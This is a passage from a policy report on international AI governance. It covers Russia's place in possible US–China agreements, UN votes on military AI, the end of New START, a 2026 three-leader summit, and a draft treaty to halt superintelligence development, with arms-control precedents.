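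Russian models are also weak, and most of them are built on a Chinese one. The newspaper Izvestia wrote in July that hardly anyone was likely to catch up with the Americans and the Chinese, so others would have to adapt. Some of the causes of Russia's weakness are several years old. Bendett (2022) warned in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, published weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, that sanctions and the emigration of specialists could hurt Russia's high-tech economy for years.

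A foreign developer could bring its own hardware, however, and Russia is shorter of chips than of electricity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need less than 1% of the capacity of Russia's data centres. Russia would still be a poor refuge, because Ukrainian drones can reach its data centres, as they did in October, and American sanctions would make it hard to import so many chips except through China. China could therefore block much of this route if it were willing to confront its partner.

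The United States and China could probably start without Russia if they limited only frontier models and China helped keep chips out of Russia. This would not work for nuclear command or drones, because Russia already has the weapons and needs very little computing power to automate them further.

### What Russian leaders said in autumn 2026

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote on Telegram on 14 September that fears about AI were real but that it was unclear whether AI would destroy humanity, according to the state broadcaster RT. He thought it more likely that AI software running a factory or a transport hub would cause enormous damage, for example by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station. He believed AI developers were afraid of the lawsuits that would follow.

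Medvedev wrote that countries should try to agree on principles for using AI, but that this would fail "because of the greed of corporations". Humanity, he said, would then have to rely on the mercy of a future superintelligence. He did not blame governments, although by then the leading AI companies had begun to ask for a slower race and Trump had not.

In his Valdai speech on 1 October, Vladimir Putin said people needed to understand the consequences of technical progress, above all in military use, according to the news agency Prime. The business newspaper Kommersant reported on 4 October that he had called the limits on AI's use in security a question of "the survival of humanity".

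Kommersant added that Russia was not currently ready for serious limits on its own military AI. The plural verb in the Russian sentence shows that it also refers to another state. This is probably the United States, since the article is mainly about Trump's new AI task force and the two countries have recently opposed the same proposals on autonomous weapons.

Putin spoke about AI again on 26 November, at a conference held by the state bank Sber. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports several points that bear on an agreement:

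- Russia should set the safety requirements for its own fundamental models itself.
- It must avoid a situation in which somebody "presses a button" and everything stops working.
- It should build data centres and develop large and small nuclear power plants for AI.
- AI could become an even more powerful weapon, but governments should not impose excessive prohibitions.

The first two points would make it hard for Russia to accept foreign inspectors or a joint off-switch. Putin did not commit Russia to an expensive race for the best model. He noted that the most advanced models kept getting more expensive, that commercial success was not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He also argued that having the latest AI did not guarantee technological superiority. Russia may therefore concentrate on using AI widely, including in its armed forces. That would make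 it less likely to breach a cap on training runs but more likely to resist limits on military use.

### How the three powers voted on military AI

Russia's record at the United Nations is more consistent than its leaders' speeches. The General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, has voted several times on autonomous weapons and in 2024 also voted on military AI more generally.

| Resolution | Russia | United States | China | Votes for, against and abstaining |
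|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Against | For | Abstained | 152, 4, 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Against | For | For | 166, 3, 15 |
| Military AI, December 2024 | Against | For | For | 159, 2, 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Against | Abstained | 164, 6, 7 |

In late 2025 the General Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 votes in favour. Russia and the United States voted against it, but China did not. The American vote is surprising after the Lima statement of 2024, though a government can keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons and still not want the General Assembly to discuss its nuclear command system.

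Russia argues that existing international law covers autonomous weapons. It wants any discussion of them to stay in Geneva, where the members of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons have debated them for more than a decade. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In October 2026 Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, cited a *Washington Post* report that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked work in Geneva on a binding agreement and got several provisions on human control removed from the text. If the report is right, these actions are hard to reconcile with Putin's statements about human survival, or with Treasury Secretary Bessent's about keeping human judgment in command.

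China's votes look more cooperative, but China has given up little by casting them. It supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons in principle, yet it has proposed defining the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

Until 2025, Russia was the only one of the three that regularly voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United States has since moved towards Russia's position, so bringing Russia into an agreement would no longer be enough. Russia and the United States could also each use the other's opposition as a reason not to accept limits.

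### The end of New START

Medvedev himself signed the last major US–Russian nuclear treaty, New START, with Barack Obama in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and each notified the other when it moved or changed its weapons. Over the treaty's life, they carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

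The other agreements were already failing. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, and Russia left in 2021.

New START ended in stages:

1. In March 2020 both sides paused inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic.
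2. In February 2021 they extended the treaty until 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension.
3. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, arguing that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling.
4. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He objected to letting Americans inspect air bases that Ukraine had attacked, in his account with Western help. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits.
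5. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not conclude a formal agreement.
6. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a new and better one.

This history gives other countries reason to doubt that Russia would honor an AI agreement. Russia stopped the inspections years before the treaty ended, because of a war unrelated to its terms. Washington could no longer certify that Russia was complying with the warhead limit, though it could still watch Russian missiles by satellite. Satellites would be a much poorer substitute for inspections under an AI agreement.

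The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 matters more to Ukraine and its supporters. In it, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Russia has its own reasons to doubt American commitments. The United States withdrew first from the treaties on missile defences and open skies, and its policy has repeatedly changed with its president. But the two countries have also carried out detailed inspections for nine years when both wanted to.

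### The Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time that the leaders of the three countries had held a joint meeting in person. The full text of their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points:

- The three countries committed themselves to reforming the United Nations.
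- They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products.
- They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

The declaration does not mention AI, but the leaders did discuss it. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), the Chinese state account of the meeting, records Putin's offer to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. According to RT, Putin told reporters the same day that AI had come up and that "on the whole everyone agreed" to pay attention to some uses of it so that they did not create security threats. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reports that the leaders discussed threats from AI.

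Putin did not say which uses he meant. Xinhua's summary of Trump's remarks covers nuclear weapons and dialogue but not AI, so the claim that Trump agreed depends on Putin's account. The claim is plausible because agreeing to pay attention involves no commitment. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reports that Trump had vowed earlier that day to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. The "guardrails" that Trump endorsed in Shenzhen came from his conversation with Xi.

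A week later Putin said that international cooperation on using AI, including in social services, had been a central theme in Shenzhen. According to Prime, he was talking about the wider APEC summit, where RT reports he had offered to share Russian expertise in AI with other members. Cooperation on using AI is a less contentious subject than limits on military AI, and his remarks are not evidence of a three-way agreement.

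The planned nuclear dialogue could eventually cover AI in nuclear command. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller. Beijing might find it easier to accept talks on keeping AI out of launch decisions, since they would not affect how many warheads it has. Xi also called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries. These would include Russia, which is not part of the US–China incident channel.

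All three governments kept their commitments loose. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. He hoped the meetings would continue and said the three had reached mutual understanding on several subjects, "if not an agreement", according to the state television site Vesti. He called the summit serious work but not yet a new format, according to a Vesti headline. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said working-level officials would keep coordinating.

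Russia gained from the meeting without having to concede anything on AI. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told Reuters that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status". The point about international courts also suited Putin, who has been under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant since 2023. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, writes that Trump and Putin both raised Ukraine at the meeting, but the declaration does not mention it.

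Trump had pushed for the three-way meeting, and hosting it let Xi present himself as a central figure in world affairs, according to analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). If both want more such meetings, Putin can ask for concessions on other subjects in return for attending.

### Four ways to include Russia

Russia could take part from the beginning, through China, through a forum of nuclear states, or later.

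| Route | Main price | Main risk | Effect of the Ukraine war and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member | Russia helps to write the rules and may demand unrelated concessions | One more government can block or wreck the agreement | Severe: many Western politicians would object, and Russia would want sanctions eased |
| Entry through China | Washington relies on Beijing, and Beijing has to police its partner | Little influence over Russian weapons | Moderate: sanctions increase China's leverage, but Beijing may not use it |
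| Forum of the five recognised nuclear states | The agreement covers little beyond nuclear weapons | Pledges that nobody can check | Moderate: Britain and France support Ukraine but already belong to the forum |
| Later accession | Russia is free to do as it likes in the meantime | Forbidden projects move to Russia, or Russia joins only for a high price | Lowest at first, since nobody has to ease sanctions |

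#### Founding member

This route would answer Moscow's complaint that others write the rules, and make it harder for Russia to dismiss an agreement as an American or US–Chinese plan. But several proposals would reward members with access to AI infrastructure, and giving Russia that access would mean lifting the controls that keep advanced chips out of the country.

American politics makes this harder. A 2017 law lets Congress review any major easing of sanctions on Russia, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen summit "a betrayal of the United States". A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so Russian membership could prevent the United States from joining its own agreement.

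With Russia as a founder, each founder would also have to trust two rivals instead of one. That might be acceptable for nuclear command, where an agreement without Russia would achieve little. For frontier models, the United States and China would be accepting a major drawback to gain the consent of a country with very few chips.

#### Entry through China

China could promise the United States not to supply chips to unmonitored Russian projects, and could make Russia's access to newer Chinese models depend on good behaviour. Russia might also join the world AI organisation that China has proposed, without signing anything with the United States.

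This route relies on a real dependence, but Putin's fear that somebody might press a button applies to China as much as to the United States. If Beijing used its leverage openly, Russia would have more reason to build its own data centres. China might also prefer to keep that leverage for other purposes. It could not take back open-weight models that Russians had already downloaded, and it has no obvious way to make Russia change its nuclear command system or stop using autonomous drones in Ukraine.

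#### The five recognised nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Their governments have met on nuclear questions since 2009, so they would not need a new institution. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. China and the United States made a similar statement in Lima in 2024, which left Russia as the only one of the five without such a pledge at that point.

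A common pledge would require little of Russia, which could make one without giving up any chips or first winning relief from sanctions. But neither Russia nor the others could check whether the other side was complying. The forum also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The five governments' last major joint statement did not stop Russia from using nuclear threats, which shows how limited such a pledge can be. On 3 January 2022 they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Putin soon put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. A promise about AI in nuclear command might hold better, because keeping humans in charge is also in Russia's own interest.

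#### Later accession

The United States and China could agree on frontier models first and let Russia join later. This would avoid a fight over sanctions at the start, and inspectors could test their methods in the two countries that have most of the chips.

Nuclear history shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. France and China refused to sign the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The ban worked for the countries that joined, but France continued such tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Both countries stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and before joining, China reportedly gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear bomb. The treaty survived, but Pakistan had become a nuclear power by the time China joined.

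Russia could do similar damage by hosting foreign developers or helping other states outside the agreement. To discourage this, the founders could set the terms of entry in advance, so that Russia could not get a better offer by waiting. They would also have to keep monitoring Russia's stock of chips, because if algorithms kept improving at the present rate, a few hundred chips could become a serious problem in about two and a half years.

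## Who may lead, and who accepts it

Founders who set the terms of entry in advance claim a right to make rules for countries that had no part in writing them. Other governments may comply because they fear the consequences of refusing. They may also grant the founders legitimacy, which means accepting that the founders have the right to set rules, as distinct from the power to impose them. Rules without legitimacy are hard to enforce, because a government that complies only under pressure will try to evade them.

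Every possible leader in AI needs some states that accept its right to lead and others that deny it. Japan might follow American rules that Russia would reject on principle. Pakistan has signed up to an AI organisation that China founded and the United States has stayed out of. Such a leader can assemble a coalition fairly easily, but the coalition may lack the countries that matter most.

### Capability, representation and conduct

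People justify leadership in AI in three main ways. The argument from capability is that those who build the technology must set its rules, because only they know how it works and can change it. Anthropic's case for leadership by democracies relies partly on this argument. But builders also profit from lax rules.

The argument from representation is that everyone who could be harmed must have a say. A pathogen designed with an American or Chinese model could kill people in Nigeria, which builds no frontier models. But a majority of states cannot switch off a data centre in another country, and one vote per state represents people very unevenly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

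The argument from conduct is that a state that wants to lead must first accept the limits it wants from others. Accepting them first would reassure rivals, but the state may lose part of its lead in AI and find that nobody follows.

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| | Capability | Representation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very strong: the best models and 72% of AI computing power | Weak: about 4% of the world's people | Weak: it revoked its own reporting rule and opposes "robust regulation" |
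| China | Strong in models, much weaker in chips | Moderate: about 17% of the world's people, and support from many developing countries | Mixed: it regulates AI services at home but has accepted no outside inspection of its models |
| Russia | Very weak in AI, very strong in nuclear arms | Weak: under 2% of the world's people | Weak: it stopped New START inspections and uses autonomous drones in Ukraine |
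| United Nations | None of its own | Very strong: 193 member states | Hard to judge: it has no frontier models to limit |

A claimant can be strong in one column and weak in another because capability and broad membership are hard to combine. Frontier AI takes so much money and hardware that very few countries can build it, so a group chosen for its capability leaves out nearly all states. The UN can include nearly all of them because membership doesn't depend on being able to build frontier AI.

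Good conduct, like any reassurance, is convincing only if it requires some sacrifice. Russia would give up almost nothing by promising never to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The same promise from the United States would mean much more, because American companies have the chips to break it. The United States therefore has the best opportunity to earn legitimacy through restraint, but it also has the most to lose.

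### The United Nations

In 2024 both the United States and China used the UN General Assembly to lead on AI. The United States sponsored a resolution in March that called for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). In July China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote.

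This consensus did not last. In August 2025 the Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States considered the panel an overreach by the UN.

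The UN's AI panel cannot inspect laboratories, so its influence depends on whether governments believe it. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He argues that bodies that lose this balance also lose their authority. The panel starts at a disadvantage because the United States voted against it and most of the companies whose models it has to assess are American.

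Demand for a UN role is nonetheless strong. At the end of the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, its president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that had spoken about AI, up from five in 2022. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that fewer had raised climate change or human rights. Many countries have had no other forum. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them.

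A vote in late November 2026 showed how much a proposal's sponsor can matter. Russia introduced a resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft supported the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Russia's deputy representative at the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that the supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. According to Vesti, the sponsors also did not want chosen states or companies to monopolise AI.

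Only 41% of UN members voted for Russia's resolution, whereas 61% had voted for the panel's members in February. European governments had backed the panel then, so many of the votes against the resolution were probably not votes against the panel. The comparison is imperfect, because the resolution also covered access to technology and the UN's wider role. But if Russia's sponsorship explains the lower vote, it made support for bodies that most countries want look weaker than it is.

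### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. No country formally announced it would join until a year later. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

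Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to the ceremony, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's administration, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", as quoted in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

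Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, the state broadcaster CCTV reported: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By 9 November China counted 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, so Russia and the others had signed but not yet ratified it. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building AI skills and resources in the global South, according to Xinhua.

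WAICO strengthens China's claim to represent other countries. Mills reports that in October China also published the Xiong'an Vision, which combines rules centred on the UN with more open-source cooperation for developing countries. WAICO may complement the UN, or Beijing may use it to get results when the UN is divided. None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU. WAICO can therefore do little about American frontier models, and China has not offered to let it inspect Chinese ones.

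### Summits and clubs

Several other forums deal with AI, but none has both broad membership and the power to enforce anything.

| Venue | Who takes part | Powers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all member states | Assessment and discussion, civilian AI only | Wide support, no binding rules |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Cooperation and help for developing countries | A founding agreement that China has ratified |
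| AI summits since 2023 | Countries the host invites | Voluntary declarations | Company safety pledges and an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Military AI summits (REAIM) | Countries the hosts invite | Voluntary principles for armed forces | Three texts, with declining support |
| BRICS | 11 members, including China, Russia, India and Brazil | Joint statements | A 2025 statement calling for AI governance led by the UN |
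| G7 | 7 rich democracies and the EU | Joint statements and voluntary codes | A 2023 code of conduct for AI developers |

The G7 countries include the United States and several important suppliers to the chip industry, so they could agree on rules that affect most of the world's computing power. In a code of conduct, they ask developers to test their systems and manage the risks, and about 20 organisations published reports on how they did so in the first round of reporting. The other members excluded Russia from the group in 2014 over Crimea, and neither Russia nor China has much reason to accept the group's rules.

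BRICS has roughly half of the world's people but little of its computing power. Its members also disagree about leadership, because India and China are rivals.

Outside the UN, the summits are the only one of these venues where the United States and China have often taken part together. The lists of signatories show how difficult it has been to keep both countries involved.

| Meeting | Signatories | United States | China |
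|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
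| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Britain did not invite Russia to Bletchley Park, and the Netherlands did not invite it to The Hague. The United States and China again endorsed the same text in New Delhi, but it was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. At the summits on military AI, both countries signed a general call to action in 2023, but by 2026 neither would sign a text that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged armed forces to assess the risks.

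### A draft treaty with a council of two

Some researchers would leave these broad forums aside and begin with the two countries that could build superintelligence. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

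The draft has 15 articles, most of them modelled on arms-control treaties. These are its main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed only with advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
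| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify | Banned |

The upper limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the 10^26 in the American reporting rule of 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the lower figure, 10^24, by mid-2025. They chose this limit as a guess with a safety margin. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Exceptions could cover self-driving cars, medical systems and safety tests, and people could keep using existing models.

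An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. The Council would choose a Director-General, who would head a technical body of inspectors and specialists. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

The draft leaves the Council's enlargement to negotiation. Scher and colleagues name states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" as likely additions, and note that the UN Security Council's permanent members will join the treaty only if it serves their interests. The Council could invite other countries to its debates without giving them a vote. All treaty members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their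 recommendations. An amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it.

States that refused to join would still face restrictions. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though outsiders could rent monitored computing power in member states. If there was credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyberattacks to military strikes as a last resort. The other members would agree not to retaliate. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

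Taiwan needs special treatment, because it makes most of the chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Why only two members, and why others might refuse

Scher and colleagues propose a small Council because it would reflect who has the power to build superintelligence and could respond quickly as AI changes. Under their rules, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

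Simple arithmetic supports the argument about speed. Suppose that each member of a council would approve a useful change with the same probability, a, and that all n members must agree:

chance of approval = a^n

| Members with a veto | Each approves 90% of useful changes | Each approves 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 74% |
| 193 | Almost 0% | 2% |

However, the delay comes from the vetoes, not the number of members. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members but decides by vote. In February 2006 the Board referred Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. If every member had held a veto, any of the three that voted against could have blocked the referral.

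The arithmetic is also based on members deciding independently, but each rival may distrust a proposal because the other likes it. A deadlock would leave the limits unchanged, and they would in effect become looser whenever algorithms improved despite the research ban.

The more serious objection is that other countries will not obey rules made by two rivals. Together the United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI computing power but only about a fifth of its people. Surprise inspections of suspicious sites would need both countries' consent, so Washington could block one in Texas and Beijing could block one in Inner Mongolia, but Brazil could not block one on its own territory. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector.

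The plan would bind the United States and China to the same limits as other states, so their conduct would give them a much stronger claim to lead than either has now. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up the American lead. But the two countries could keep using the powerful models they had already trained, and nobody else could build an equivalent while the ban lasted. The French or Indian government might see equal limits as a way to make the current ranking permanent.

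Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once they understand the danger, because the two leaders, the United States and China, are so influential. This is plausible for most countries, which have few chips and so would give up little. It is less plausible for Russia, which objects in principle to rules it did not help write, and for countries that make chips or want their own frontier models.

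Yet countries sometimes follow rules written by a small group. In 1988 central bankers and bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel on how much capital banks must hold. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rules, although most had no seat on the Basel committee. They had strong commercial reasons to do so, because foreign banks and investors expected it, and the committee never threatened military force against countries that refused.

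### The case for waiting until a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House doubt that either a council of two or a universal forum could produce binding limits at present. In their March 2026 paper, they call binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible", and they blame political and economic interests rather than a lack of foresight. Governments that are counting on AI for growth do not want to slow it down. American companies attracted $110 billion of private AI investment in one year, and forecasters expected Chinese AI investment to reach $98 billion in 2025, an increase of 48%.

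They find the same reluctance elsewhere. The EU has shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness, and Britain has put American investment ahead of the AI law its government promised. The UN, the OECD, the G20 and regional bodies have not made substantial progress, in their view, and generally cannot overrule sovereign states. Governments also disagree on basic facts about AI, and companies hold most of the relevant information.

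They therefore expect rapid progress only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging. A crisis also leaves leaders less time and makes it harder for any of them to block an agreement. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their cybersecurity authorities. The response to COVID-19, however, was much more disjointed.

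Besides the ready-made treaty texts and back-channels, the proposals include preparations that states can begin separately. Governments would give their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, with agreed triggers and democratic oversight. Engineers would develop ways to shut down dangerous models, stop failures from spreading and distribute repairs quickly. Companies would share more information with governments, and officials would work out how to explain an AI crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

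Events since March are consistent with the Chatham House argument, although nine months is a short test. The US–China dialogue, the incident channel and the Shenzhen declaration impose no binding limits. But states have sometimes banned a weapon before a disaster. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Armies gave up little by accepting it, which suggests that states have less need of a crisis when an agreement requires them to give up little, so the argument applies much more strongly to a cap on frontier models than to a common definition of an AI incident.

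A crisis might also change which countries others accept as leaders. The 2008 financial crisis began in the American housing market, and afterwards the rich countries could hardly claim the sole right to supervise world finance. In 2009 governments turned a small forum on financial stability, which the G7 had founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board and admitted all the G20 countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. If an American AI system caused a disaster, the United States might have to share control of the response. A treaty text prepared in advance would help only if other countries still accepted its sponsor.

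### Whether a small core and a universal forum can coexist

The Financial Stability Board grew out of a small group, and the UN has combined a powerful core with universal membership since 1945. Every member has a vote in the General Assembly, but binding orders come from the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. At the founding conference in San Francisco, smaller countries led by Australia tried to restrict the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show what would happen to it if they succeeded. Their amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and the smaller countries still joined the UN.

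The Security Council can also extend a core group's agreement to all other states. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The five permanent members had negotiated the text for months before showing it to the ten elected ones. Several countries complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature, and many were slow to comply. The Council could impose a US–Chinese rule against the misuse of AI in the same way, but only with the consent of Russia, Britain and France.

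The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a closer precedent because two rivals wrote the first version. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee. The bargain was openly unequal, since countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons while all others had to renounce them and accept inspections.

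Other countries got the American and Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed to include a stronger guarantee of access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and regular review conferences. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it now has 191 parties. Leadership by two powers can therefore be combined with a universal forum. In this case the two powers supplied the draft and much of the pressure behind it, and changes made through the forum rendered it more acceptable to other countries.

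| | Security Council | NPT | 2025 draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged states | Five permanent members | Five nuclear-weapon states | The United States and China |
| Their privilege | A veto | They may keep nuclear weapons | A veto over rules, surprise inspections and amendments |
| Do the main limits bind them? | Yes, but they can veto enforcement | No, they only promise to negotiate | Yes |
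| What other members can do | Block a decision if seven of the 15 members withhold support | Refuse to ratify an amendment, which then does not bind them | Recommend changes |
| Growth of the privileged group | None since 1945 | None; the 1967 cut-off prevents it | Possible if both members agree |

The draft AI treaty sets fairer limits than the NPT but gives other countries less say in changing them. Its promise to enlarge its Council may also bring little change. The UN Security Council has grown only once, in 1965, when it gained four elected seats and no permanent ones. Under the AI draft, China could block Japan and the United States could block Russia, so the Council might stay at two members or admit new ones only in pairs.

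Inequality has damaged the NPT without destroying it. India refused to join and later called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left. Many members think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

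Although the world has survived four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, Scher and colleagues do not think it could survive even one state building superintelligence in defiance of their treaty. If they are right, an AI agreement needs a much better record than the NPT's, and resentment among a few capable countries is far more dangerous. That is a reason to give those countries more influence from the start, even if it slows decisions. If the danger is smaller or develops more gradually, an agreement could tolerate a few holdouts, as the NPT has.

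The main argument for letting the core begin first is that a wider negotiation could take too long. The NPT took about two and a half years to get from the identical drafts to entry into force. If the present trend on METR's measure continued, the tasks AI can complete would become more than 300 times as long in that period. Washington and Beijing could limit their own training runs while a wider forum negotiated the rest. This would bring the first limits into effect sooner and strengthen their claim to lead based on their conduct.

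The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union similarly stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. France, which had no part in the talks, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union cited the French tests, among other reasons, when it resumed its own in September 1961, and the three countries did not sign a test ban until 1963.

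## How other states could be brought in

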